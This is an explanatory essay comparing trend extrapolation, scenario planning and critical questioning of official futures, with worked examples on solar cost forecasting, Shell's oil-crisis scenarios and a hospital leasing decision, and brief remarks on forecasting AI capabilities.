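# Trend extrapolation, scenario planning and the questioning of official futures, with their use in forecasting AI capabilities

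## What the three approaches are and what an official future is

Foresight is the organised study of possible futures, usually to inform a decision that has to be made now. Governments use it to plan power stations and budgets, companies use it to plan investment, and universities teach it as futures studies. Its three main approaches are to extend measured trends, to write several contrasting accounts of what could happen, and to question the future that an institution already takes for granted.

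Suppose a government wants to know how much electricity its country will need in ten years, because new power stations and transmission lines take about that long to build.

An analyst who uses trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and extends it forward. If a country now uses 300 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and use has grown by about 2% a year for two decades, the estimate for ten years from now is 300 × 1.02¹⁰, or roughly 366 terawatt-hours. Growth varied from year to year, so the analyst would add a range, such as 331 terawatt-hours (at 1% a year) to 403 (at 3%).

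A scenario planner would start from the decision that depends on the number, such as whether to build two more power stations. The arts and research group FoAM sets out the usual steps in *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*. The planner lists the forces that could affect the answer. Some are predetermined elements, developments already under way that will occur in every scenario, such as the ageing of people already born. Others are critical uncertainties, important forces whose outcome nobody knows, such as how fast households switch to electric heating or whether heavy industry stays in the country. Crossing two critical uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, gives four scenarios. The planner works out what the government should build in each, then picks signposts, observable events that would show which scenario is unfolding.

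A researcher from critical futures studies, the school that examines whose interests, assumptions and worldviews an image of the future reflects, would start by examining the ministry's question. They would ask who produced the existing demand forecast, and whether that body earns money by building power stations. They would also ask why the ministry treats demand as a quantity to meet rather than one to influence, and whether a question about warm homes would lead to insulation instead of turbines. This work may lead the ministry to ask for a different figure, even though the researcher may never produce one.

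### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and images

A forecast is a statement about what will happen or how likely it is, while a projection gives the result that follows if certain assumptions hold. Economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published three projections of the American economy over the next decade. In the high-growth version of the labour force, women moved rapidly into paid work and the participation rates of black and white men under 65 converged. In the middle version, women accounted for most of the expansion, and the low version included only moderate increases. Kutscher (1981), in *New economic projections*, told readers to review the assumptions and decide which version suited their purposes. Many readers skip that step and treat the middle version as a forecast.

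The bureau also called its versions scenarios, a word that scenario planners use more strictly. For them, a scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future, usually one of a contrasting set. The guide *What If?* (Scearce and Fulton, 2004) describes scenarios as hypotheses and recommends three or four at a time. The futurist Jim Dator makes a similar distinction in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (2009). He reserves "alternative futures" for accounts that rest on different ideas of how the world works, not for high, medium and low variations on one set of variables.

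"Image of the future" is the broadest of these terms. It covers any picture of the future that people hold or publish, whether or not they present it as a prediction. Dator gathered such images from corporate plans, politicians' speeches, laws, opinion polls, science fiction and the closing chapters of books on other subjects. He first looked for the one true future that good data would reveal, but concluded that the field should study the images themselves, since people act on them. An image can also have a purpose beyond accuracy. The Hudson Institute's *The First Task* argues that a persuasive picture of a desirable future is important for morale and consensus, but insists that the institute would publish a gloomy picture if it believed one. Readers of such a text have to judge it both as a forecast and as an attempt to persuade them.

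Futurists also sort futures by the kind of judgement behind them. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, gives the following definitions, which build on a classification from 1978:

- Possible futures might happen, but may depend on knowledge that nobody has yet.
- Plausible futures could happen, given how we now understand nature and society.
- Probable futures are likely to happen, usually because current trends point to them.
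- Preferable futures are those that someone thinks ought to happen.

The probable futures lie inside the plausible ones, and the plausible inside the possible. Voros puts a single "projected" future at the centre, the continuation of the past through the present. Preferable futures can fall into any of these groups, because people can want something unlikely or even something others consider absurd. In the electricity example, growth near 2% a year is probable, a doubling of demand through electric heating and transport is plausible, and a grid that runs on an energy source still unknown to physics is at most possible.

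People assign ideas to these categories at a particular moment, and the same idea can later move to another category. Voros's example is the 1969 Moon landing, which was once thought ridiculous and passed through most of the categories before it happened. Each of the three approaches works mainly with different categories. Extrapolation produces the projected future and the probable ones around it, while scenario planners look for variety among plausible futures. Critical researchers ask who drew the boundaries between the categories and whose preferences count.

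### Official futures

An official future is the future that an organisation or government assumes in its plans, whether or not anyone has written it down. The term comes from scenario planning. Global Business Network (GBN), an American scenario-planning consultancy, used it in a slightly narrower sense. The glossary that Scearce and Fulton wrote for GBN defines the official future as an explicit statement of the beliefs about the outside world that a group implicitly expects to come true, so someone must first draw those beliefs out of the group.

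Their guide describes how to identify an organisation's official future. A facilitator asks people inside the organisation what they consider certain and what they consider open about the future of their field. The facilitator also reads the existing strategy for what it implies, drafts a summary of the shared assumptions, and asks the same people to correct it. Outsiders then say what they would dispute. Finally, the decision-makers compare the result with events and with the organisation's conduct, which may not match what its members say they believe. Some planners use the finished text as the first scenario of a set and write the others as departures from it.

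Many official futures are stated openly. A finance ministry's budget rests on a published growth forecast, and a technology company's roadmap gives dates for products that do not exist yet. Others go unstated because nobody involved disputes them. A hospital board that signs a thirty-year lease on a large building has assumed that patients will keep travelling to hospitals, though its minutes may not mention this.

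Practitioners disagree about whether official futures are usually stated. *Official future*, a page in the online notebook Futures Garden, quotes the historian Nils Gilman, who holds that every human group shares assumptions, usually unstated, about what is going to happen. The page argues instead that an official future is usually stated, and gives the example of a car company that publishes a timeline for self-driving vehicles. The company's managers may not believe the timeline, but they will put it on record for shareholders, customers and the public. The two usages are compatible if one distinguishes what an organisation announces, what its members believe and what its spending assumes. Differences between these are often the most informative thing about an official future.

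Official futures are often extrapolated trends. Drawing on years of workshops, Dator reports that most people, when first asked about the future, describe a continuation of the present. They expect good times if times are good, and more terrorism if terrorism dominates the news. He does not consider this foolish, since continuation was a reasonable assumption for most of history. He also says that "continued growth" is the official view of all modern governments, educational systems and organisations. That is a sweeping claim, but few finance ministries publish a budget that assumes permanent decline. Extrapolation is also practical, because a budget needs one figure for next year and last year's growth rate is the one that the fewest colleagues will contest.

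Official futures do not always match the trend, however. Dator notes that where an economy is stagnating or shrinking, the official image becomes *renewed* growth, which breaks with the trend. The car company's timeline also describes something that has not happened before. An official future can therefore be wrong because it follows a trend too closely or because it departs from one without good reason. In the second case, the trend line is the better basis for criticizing it.

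### Empirical, interpretive and critical research

The political scientist Sohail Inayatullah proposed the best-known classification of the underlying philosophies. *Deconstructing and reconstructing the future* (Inayatullah, 1990) distinguished predictive, cultural and critical ways of knowing, which his later work calls empirical, interpretive and critical.

Inayatullah (1998), in *Pedagogy, Culture and Futures Studies*, gives the fullest account. Empirical researchers treat language as a neutral description of reality and try to predict the future, mostly by linear forecasting. Interpretive researchers compare the images of the future held by different nations, sexes or ethnic groups, and look for insight into the differences. Critical researchers want to unsettle the categories themselves. For example, an empirical researcher forecasts the size of a population, while an interpretive one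 asks how different civilisations think about population. A critical researcher asks why governments count "population" rather than speak of communities or people. Inayatullah's *Causal Layered Analysis* (1998) adds the question of why growth rates receive more attention than levels of consumption. Inayatullah prefers to combine all three approaches.

Trend extrapolation belongs with empirical research, though few forecasters would accept his description of that category. He writes that prediction assumes a deterministic universe, and lists astrologers beside economists among the experts it favours. A forecaster who publishes a range, or a probability of 70%, does not assume determinism, only that events are regular enough for the past to give some information about the future.

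Scenario planning is harder to classify because some projects are empirical and others are interpretive. Inayatullah observes that empirical researchers use scenarios as minor deviations from the norm, which describes the three labour-force projections well. The GBN method is closer to interpretation because it aims to expose and change participants' assumptions. But its users also sort driving forces into certain and uncertain ones as if these were facts about the world, and a company's managers seldom compare the worldviews of different civilisations.

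The questioning of official futures corresponds most closely to critical research, but scenario planners do it too, and they supplied the term. A GBN facilitator asks whether the official future is accurate and useful to the organisation. A critical researcher also asks whom it benefits and which other futures it crowds out. Inayatullah's own method, causal layered analysis, examines a claim at four levels, from headline to myth, and its results often become scenarios. *Futures Studies*, his later essay for BBVA OpenMind, adds a fourth type of research, participatory action learning, in which the people concerned develop their own categories and forecasts. That type overlaps with much scenario work.

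*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) instead classifies studies by what the user needs to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. This classification is more convenient for someone commissioning a study. It has obvious categories for extrapolation and scenarios, but none for research that questions the target.

### Origins of the field

Forecasting became a profession after the Second World War, although Andersson (2012) traces its roots to interwar planning and the longer history of national accounting. Weapons took so long to develop that military planners had to estimate what an enemy might be able to do decades later. The US Air Force created the think tank RAND partly in response, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?* Herman Kahn, an early RAND employee, brought scenarios from military planning to companies in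 the 1960s. One of them was the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where Pierre Wack and Edward Newland built the planning system that made scenarios famous through the oil shocks of the 1970s. Peter Schwartz popularised the method in a 1991 book, and by 2007 *The Current state of scenario development* described the two-by-two matrix as the default technique for consultants and organisations. The critical school has separate origins. Andersson shows that futurists in the 1960s already disagreed over whether prediction should be used to control certain futures or to protest against them. Critical approaches contributed to the field's theory in the 1980s and 1990s, according to Kristóf's *Development tendencies and turning points of futures studies*.

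### Three terms from AI

Forecasters of artificial intelligence use all three approaches, and three of their terms need explaining. A *model* is the trained program inside an AI product such as a chatbot, and a *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models with one another and over time. Benchmarks supply much of the past data from which people extrapolate, but once models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores level off even if their abilities continue to grow.

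The *time horizon*, a measure that the research organisation METR introduced, avoids part of this difficulty by using task length as its scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It may need only minutes to complete them, and the figure does not mean that it can run unattended for two hours. Futurists have long used "time horizon" differently, to mean the number of years that a study looks ahead.

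### Where the approaches disagree

The approaches disagree most sharply about whether trends last. Wack (1985) held that no single right projection can be deduced from past behaviour, because uncertainty had become a structural feature of the business environment rather than an occasional disturbance. A forecaster who extrapolates trends would reply that many curves have continued through wars and recessions, and that a planner who ignores them discards the best evidence available.

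Scenario users disagree about whether some scenarios are more likely than others. Dator maintains that his four generic futures (continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation) are equally probable in the long run and deserve equal attention. FoAM thinks scenarios differ in likelihood and asks participants which one they find most probable. This matters because a government that cannot say whether a scenario has a 5% or a 50% chance will struggle to decide how much to spend on preparing for it.

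It is also unclear how far to trust official forecasts. One can check their calibration, meaning whether events occur as often as the stated probabilities imply, or check whether their errors are always too high or always too low. Critical researchers would add that an accurate forecast can still serve someone's interests, for instance by making one policy look inevitable.

Accuracy is harder to define when people respond to a forecast. A reflexive forecast is one whose publication changes the chance that it comes true. For example, a warning of power cuts may prompt the investment that prevents them. The difficulty is greatest with a self-forecast, which comes from the party whose conduct largely decides the outcome. An AI developer makes a self-forecast when it announces what its models will be able to do in three years, because it also decides how much to spend on building them.

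## The case for extrapolating measured trends

People who extrapolate trends do not usually claim to know why a trend will continue. They argue that a long measured record is better evidence than the latest explanation of why it must end. Solar power is a good example. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, noted that its cost had recently risen, partly because materials had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time had a plausible reason to think that the long decline was over. But by 2013 a solar module cost only $0.82 per watt of capacity, and prices had fallen by about 10% a year on average since 1980, according to Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*

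Anyone can also test a simple rule by hindcasting, which means applying it to the figures up to, say, 1990 and comparing the result with what happened next. Human experts cannot be tested this way because they cannot forget what happened after 1990. Farmer and Lafond add that experts may follow one another or have an interest in the answer. For several decades, for example, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond still recommend using expert opinion alongside extrapolation.

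Finally, an extrapolated curve gives a date and an error range, so readers can score it later. In 2020 Sevilla and Riedel extended trends in quantum computing and estimated a less than 5% chance that a machine able to break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, would exist before 2039. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) describes the breakthrough forecasts of the magazine *MIT Technology Review* as poor, and suggests that monitoring rates of improvement might produce better ones.

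### Exponential and logistic curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it changes by the same percentage every year:

Y(t) = Y₀ × e^(gt)

Here Y₀ is the starting value, t is the number of years and g is the growth rate, which is negative for a falling cost. The doubling time is 0.69/g, or about seven years when g is 0.10. The curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

The best-known example is Moore's law. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) recounts how Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on leading chips had roughly doubled every year since 1959. He expected this to continue for at least a decade. Chip makers also treated the trend as a target, which makes it an unusual test of forecasting. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology that improves exponentially, and forecasters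 fit exponential curves to the time horizons of AI models.

The obvious objection is that nothing grows exponentially forever. The logistic curve includes a ceiling, L:

Y(t) = L / (1 + a × e^(−bt))

The constant a sets when growth takes off and b sets how steep it is. Growth is almost exponential at first, is fastest when Y reaches half of the ceiling L, and then slows. The Gompertz curve, another common S-shaped curve, grows fastest earlier, at about 37% of the ceiling.

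Early data cannot show which curve a technology is following. The table shows three technologies that all start at 1 and initially double every year.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 126 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After five years, the technology with the lowest ceiling is only 3% below the exponential. That is less than the random yearly variation in most of the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied. Ten years later the two differ by a factor of more than 30. The percentage gap between the curves roughly equals the share of the ceiling that the technology has reached, so a 10% gap appears only when performance is already at a tenth of its limit. In practice the gap is even harder to see, because fitting an exponential with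 a slightly lower growth rate can hide part of it.

This problem affects sceptics as well as enthusiasts, because a logistic curve fitted to early data will have a ceiling whose height depends mostly on noise. A useful ceiling has to come from other knowledge, such as the fact that a test score cannot exceed 100%. Farmer and Lafond use a physical limit in the same way. Coal power stations are typically about one third efficient, so even doubling their efficiency would only halve the fuel needed. The price of solar modules roughly halved about every seven and a half years. Where Farmer and Lafond had no such limit, they fitted no ceiling and relied on the error range to allow for a slowdown.

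### Wright's law

Moore's law links progress to the calendar. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, links it to production. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes:

C(x) = B × x^(−w)

In the formula C = Bx^(−w), C is the cost of one unit, x is the total number made so far, and B and w are constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the cost falls by the same share each time. If that share is 20% and the hundredth aircraft costs $1 million, the two-hundredth costs $800,000 and the four-hundredth $640,000. Each further 20% saving requires twice as many additional aircraft as the last.

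*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated w at 0.38 for solar modules, which means that the price fell by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. The usual explanation is that companies learn by making things, but larger factories and research also reduce costs. Causation may also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues consider the correlation well established and the causal link unproven. A government subsidy for production will lower future costs only if production is part of the cause.

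Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if cost falls exponentially at a rate m and cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, then Wright's law follows, with w = m/g. In the solar data, m is 0.121 and g is 0.318, so m/g is 0.38, the value Lafond and colleagues estimated directly. Separating the laws would require data on many technologies whose production sped up or slowed down sharply. Nagy and colleagues explain that if the growth of solar production suddenly accelerated, cost would fall faster under Wright's law but at an unchanged rate under Moore's.

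### Tests on past data

Much of the early evidence for simple rules comes from business. As an engineer at Eastman Kodak in the early 1960s, J. Scott Armstrong tested exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which recent observations count most. It predicted orders for colour prints better than an employee who had made those forecasts for years. Armstrong (1984), in *Forecasting by Extrapolation*, then reviewed 39 published comparisons of simple and sophisticated methods. The difference was negligible in 21, the sophisticated method did better in 11, and the simple method did better in seven. Other researchers had since challenged three of the 11 results favouring sophisticated methods, and three more were for exponential smoothing, which was available before 1960. Excluding those six, sophisticated methods did better in five comparisons and simple ones in seven.

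Armstrong found the result puzzling because many of the sophisticated methods had seemed sensible. He noted that complex models fit historical data better but did not forecast better, and he advised forecasters to average three or four simple methods instead. His review has limited relevance to technology because it mainly covered short-range forecasts in business and economics, such as sales and company earnings. Another limit is that he decided himself which methods counted as sophisticated. The review supports simple methods over complex ones, but it provides little evidence about whether a trend will last for 20 years.

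Tsai and colleagues reviewed research on technology forecasting, narrowing 5,498 articles to the 25 that tested their forecasts on data not used to fit them. Growth curves, including exponentials, S-shaped curves and Wright's law, made up 39% of the methods used. Machine learning, in which the reviewers included ordinary linear regression, made up 26%, and time-series methods such as exponential smoothing made up 25%.

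No method was consistently best. In one study of two welding technologies, an S-shaped curve worked best for the first and a time-series model for the second. Several studies reported good results for models that combined machine learning with other techniques, but Tsai and colleagues wanted more evidence before preferring these to traditional methods. Their caution is sensible, because researchers often tested methods they had just invented, and some tests were very small, including one that used four wireless technologies. Eight of the 25 studies forecast the number of patents or scientific papers rather than how well a technology works.

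Meng and colleagues (2021) compared cost forecasts for six energy technologies with the costs later observed. Models based on Moore's and Wright's laws, which extrapolate past trends, were generally more accurate than expert judgement. Both methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall, but the experts generally did so by more.

In a much larger comparison, Nagy and colleagues tested how well six formulas would have predicted past costs for 62 technologies, using 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each. Moore's law predicts cost from time, Wright's from cumulative production, and Goddard's from annual production. The other three formulas were a delayed version of Wright's law and two combinations of these laws. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. One of the combinations, which used both time and cumulative production, had the problem that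 Armstrong had described. It fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final ranking.

The typical error in this test grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues report it as the square root of a logarithm, which I have converted to a ratio: the typical error was a factor of roughly 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty. An error of that size is small for transistors, whose cost fell by about 40% a year, but would be large for a product whose cost barely changes.

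Lafond and colleagues later repeated the comparison of Moore's law and Wright's law on 51 technologies, using a different statistical model. Wright's law was again only slightly better, even though they based its forecasts on the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

### How the error grows with time

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know in advance how wrong a forecast was likely to be. Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

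y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift, or average change per year, and n is a random shock whose typical size (its standard deviation) is K. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value of y plus τ times the drift. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage raises the cost by 20% this year, the forecast starts from the higher cost instead of returning to the old trend line.

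When the forecaster has estimated the drift from m yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error is:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from the new shocks that accumulate each year. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecaster repeats every year. The two terms are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back. The next table shows the typical error (one standard deviation) for a technology with K = 0.15.

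| Years ahead | With 5 yearly changes | With 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.18 | factor of 1.16 |
| 5 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | factor of 2.3 | factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | factor of 4.5 | factor of 2.3 |

A long record barely improves a forecast for next year, but it halves the error of a forecast 20 years ahead. This holds only if the drift is stable, because otherwise old data would be misleading. Farmer and Lafond tested this with increasingly long records, up to 16 yearly changes, and the errors kept shrinking roughly as the formula implies.

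For their main test, they made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the forecast horizon at about the predicted rate, but they were larger than the basic formula predicts. An unexpected change in one year tended to carry over into the next, so the researchers added a correction. With it, the spread of errors matched the prediction well. This is good evidence of calibration, though not fully independent, because they chose the size of the correction to match the same errors. Progress was also slightly slower than forecast at the longest horizons, where they had the least data.

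Solar modules show how the method works in practice. The price in 2013 was $0.82 per watt, the drift was −0.10, K was 0.15, and the record contained 33 yearly changes. A forecast for 2030 looks 17 years ahead:

1. The expected change in the logarithm is 17 × −0.10 = −1.70. The central forecast is therefore $0.82 × e^(−1.70), or about $0.15.
2. The basic formula gives 17 + 17²/33 = 25.8. The square root is 5.08, and multiplying by 0.15 gives a standard deviation of 0.76.
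3. The correction for surprises that carry over raises this to 1.03.
4. Two standard deviations on either side give a range of about $0.02 to $1.18, which should contain the true price 95% of the time.
5. The 2013 price is 1.65 standard deviations above the central forecast, so the chance that modules will cost at least as much in 2030 is about 5%.

The range is very wide, but it can still be useful because many decisions depend on a comparison. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and whose price showed no trend. On their figures, solar had an even chance of being cheaper by about 2024. An investor can use that estimate without knowing solar's exact future price.

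Extrapolators can also use the range to answer Wack, who thought that uncertainty made it impossible to deduce one right projection from the past. They can agree with him and still estimate how far events are likely to fall from their projection.

Fast-moving technologies have the widest forecast ranges, but a forecast can be poor on the price level and still fairly good on the date. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. For a technology with a drift of −0.50, this makes K about 0.40. With 20 yearly changes of data, the basic formula then gives a typical error of a factor of nearly five after ten years. The technology improves by that much in about three years, so a forecast of when it will reach a given price would typically be about three years out. For solar in 2030, the same calculation gives a typical error of between seven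 and eight years.

### Which technologies, which measure and which start date

All these tests may make extrapolation look more accurate than it is, because researchers can only test technologies that left a record. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize. A forecaster halfway through the period would not have known which ones to drop. The researchers got similar results when they repeated their analysis with random halves of the data, but that check cannot correct for products that failed early and never entered the database. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is probably strongly biased, because it comes from examples in earlier publications.

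Extrapolators can partly answer this objection. Nagy and colleagues included refined cane sugar, one of the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond later dropped, and its forecasts were among the most accurate. Flat trends are often easy to extrapolate. The bias also matters less when forecasting a technology that has already improved steadily for decades, but it matters a great deal for a new technology with four or five good years, because the data leave out technologies that looked similar at that age and then failed.

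The choice of measure can also change the result. Most of these studies use the cost of one unit, adjusted for inflation, but a television or a transistor today is very different from earlier ones. For solar power, the price of a module leaves out installation and storage, and Farmer and Lafond note that these other costs have not fallen as fast. Someone could forecast the module price correctly and still be wrong about the price of electricity. The laws also work less well for broader measures. When *Technological knowledge progress* (2023) applied them to 66 developing and emerging economies, the results were mixed and differed far more between laws than they do for individual products.

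The choice of start date gives a forecaster even more freedom. Solar capacity cost about $1,910 per watt (in 2013 dollars) in 1956, two years before its first practical use, on a satellite. A line from that price to the 2013 price has a drift of about −0.136 and leads to a price of $0.08 per watt in 2030. A line starting in 1980 leads to $0.15. An advocate could pick whichever suited the argument. The best protection is to publish the results for several start dates and check whether the differences fit within the error range, as they comfortably do here.

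### Breaks in the trend and trends in the inputs

Trends sometimes break. The cost of building coal power stations fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980. Farmer and Lafond did not try to predict such breaks, but their data contained several, so their test includes the resulting forecast errors. They conclude that breaks are neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless. This conclusion applies to kinds of break that have happened before in similar technologies, but not to an unprecedented one, such as a war that stops production worldwide.

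Trends can also break upwards. Information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and Nagy and colleagues infer that Moore's law is a reasonable approximation only over shorter ones. A forecaster who had extended the early rate of improvement in computing would have predicted too little progress.

Forecasters can judge more directly whether a trend will continue by looking at the inputs that sustain it. Wright's law allows this because it relates price to cumulative production. If cumulative solar production had kept growing after 2013 at the rate that Lafond and colleagues measured, it would have been more than 200 times larger by 2030, and the price would have fallen from $0.82 to about $0.11. At half that growth rate, production would have grown about 15-fold and the price would have fallen only to about $0.29. Forecasters can then ask whether the world has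 enough factories, materials and buyers for a 200-fold increase, which is easier to investigate than whether "progress" will slow down.

Forecasting solar prices from production still requires a forecast of production, and experts disagreed about how fast it would grow. Lafond and colleagues noted that most of the professional literature, including work by the International Energy Agency, expected the growth of solar power to slow because of problems such as storage. Extending the production trend is not obviously safer, because in Farmer and Lafond's exploratory work, production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. A price forecast that relies on the production trend therefore also needs an error range for production.

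## The case for planning with several scenarios

An error range calculated from past surprises is reliable only if future surprises are of a similar kind. Scenario planners worry about the times when they are not. In *Scenarios*, the first of his two articles about Shell for the *Harvard Business Review*, Wack (1985) thought forecasts were dangerous because they were usually about right. Managers come to trust a forecast that has held for ten years and build refineries based on it, and then it fails in the year when the whole strategy depends on it.

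Wack took his evidence from economics and oil. Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had tracked the best-known American forecasters since 1970. The forecasters did well for more than half the period but made four large errors, each around a turn in growth or inflation. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. In 1978, a large oil company forecast a range for world oil demand, but by 1984 demand was far below that range.

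A forecaster who uses Farmer and Lafond's methods could reply that nobody had tested these forecasts on past data, and that some had no error range. But oil had grown more steadily than any other major industry before 1973, so an error range calculated from that record would have been too narrow for the years that followed.

Wack wanted planners to separate what was already settled from what was open, and to give managers several accounts of how the open part might turn out. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He believed managers act on a mental model of their world, and that a planning document has no effect unless it changes that model. He wanted to prevent what he called "crises of perception" (quoted in Chermack's *Scenario Planning in Organizations*), in which people cannot see a new situation because they are still using old assumptions. On this view, a scenario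 that never happens can still succeed if it leads a manager to notice a change earlier or to question a plan.

### Shell and the 1973 oil crisis

In 1965 Shell introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Studies that looked further ahead then suggested that the oil market would soon favour sellers, so in 1971 the company's planners tried scenarios. They gave top managers four: no surprises, a tripling of the tax that producing countries charged on each barrel, low economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. According to Wack, the managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on an exploration project, but they could not use these scenarios, which listed uncertainties without giving them any basis for judgement.

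The planners then studied the governments that would decide how much oil to pump, comparing each exporter's reserves with its ability to spend the income usefully. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but would soon earn more than it could spend, while Indonesia needed the money but had much less oil. Wack concluded that no exporter had both the oil and the motive to meet the demand everyone was forecasting. Iran would run down its reserves quickly and so come to prefer higher prices to higher output. By 1973 the planners regarded a disruption as predetermined, and only its date, its size and the response to it as uncertain.

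That October, war broke out in the Middle East, Arab states imposed an oil embargo, and prices roughly quadrupled. In its own history of the scenarios, Shell (2013) says its decision-makers were mentally prepared because they had already imagined such a crisis.

The planning documents support part of this story. The planners correctly identified the shift of power to the producing countries and the reasons for it. They got the date wrong, since the 1972 scenarios placed the disruption in 1975, and they badly underestimated the price. The highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel, according to *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) by Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974. The price reached $13 by 1975, according to *The man who saw the future*, Art Kleiner's profile of Wack in strategy+business. Kleiner also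 writes that the planners had warned of prices as high as $10. They may have done so in meetings, but the highest figure in the written scenarios was less than half the eventual price.

It is less clear that Shell acted on the warning. Wack himself estimated that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were preparing for a disruption. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, go further, saying that the company ignored its first scenarios because a small group in London had written them without involving enough senior leaders. Shell did make an expensive investment in response to the scenarios, which had suggested that higher oil prices would favour coal and nuclear power. In 1973 it bought half of Gulf General Atomics, a nuclear reactor business, and it sold out in 1981 after concluding that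 nobody could build the reactor profitably.

Historians disagree about the scenarios' influence. Bretton Fosbrook, cited in Turnbull's *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (2022), doubts that they affected Shell's operations. Turnbull, working from Wack's papers and British government archives, concludes that the scenarios influenced both the company and Edward Heath's government, though he notes that other oil companies also warned governments about shortages. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) describes how Wack and later consultants mythologised the episode. It also argues that Shell used scenarios to persuade governments and the public that multinational oil companies had a lasting role, which is a reason to treat the company's account with care.

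Wilkinson and Kupers, a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team. In *Living in the Futures* (2013), they admire the practice but report finding "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies. The planners did see an important change coming, but nobody has shown that this made Shell richer than its rivals.

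Later scenarios from the 1970s also had mixed results. In January 1976 the planners expected nuclear power to approach half of electricity generation by 1990, a share that only a few countries reached. Their judgement of solar panels a year later was remarkably good. They identified solar panels as the one alternative to oil whose cost would fall steeply, and expected them to have no major impact until the first decades of the twenty-first century.

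### The two-axis method

Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, later popularised the simpler method of crossing two critical uncertainties in a grid. Wack had tried this in France around 1970, combining large or small supplies of natural gas with a liberalised or unchanged oil market. He found the resulting strategies obvious and simplistic, and Wilkinson and Kupers report that such grids were never central to Shell's practice. The method's advantage is speed, since a group can complete it in a day or less according to FoAM, which recommends it to novice facilitators.

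The hospital board mentioned earlier, which was about to sign a thirty-year lease, can serve as an example. All the figures are invented.

The board starts with a *focal question*, which is whether to lease a 600-bed building this year. "What is the future of health care?" would be too broad, because nobody could say which facts mattered. The planners then list the *driving forces* that could change the board's answer, such as the age of the local population, public spending on health, the supply of nurses, and equipment that lets doctors monitor patients at home.

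Next they look for *predetermined elements*. Wack gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once it has fallen, anyone who knows the river can say roughly when the high water will reach each city downstream. For the hospital, the number of local people over 75 in fifteen years is largely settled, because those people are already over 60.

The planners rank the remaining forces by importance and uncertainty. The top two become the *critical uncertainties*: whether patients receive most treatment in hospital or at home, and whether public funding is generous or tight. Each becomes an *axis*. The two should be reasonably independent, because if tight funding always pushed treatment into the home, the combination of tight funding and mostly hospital treatment could never happen.

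The group then writes a *narrative* for each combination, explaining how the world got there from the present. In Empty Floors, for example, a budget crisis leads the government to stop paying for long hospital stays. Insurers start to supply monitoring equipment, and families get used to nursing relatives at home. Ten years into the lease, the hospital is heating wards it does not use.

To work out the *implications*, the board compares three leases: 600 beds, 350 beds, or 350 beds with a right to add up to 250 more. An unused bed costs $100,000 a year. A missing bed costs $150,000, because the hospital has to pay others to treat the patient. The right to expand costs $3 million a year, and each bed added later costs $20,000 a year more than one leased now. The table shows the avoidable cost of each lease in millions of dollars a year.

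| Scenario | Beds needed | 600 beds | 350 beds | 350 beds, right to expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wards (hospital, generous) | 600 | 0 | 37.5 | 8 |
| Tight Wards (hospital, tight) | 500 | 10 | 22.5 | 6 |
| Care at Home (home, generous) | 350 | 25 | 0 | 3 |
| Empty Floors (home, tight) | 300 | 30 | 5 | 8 |
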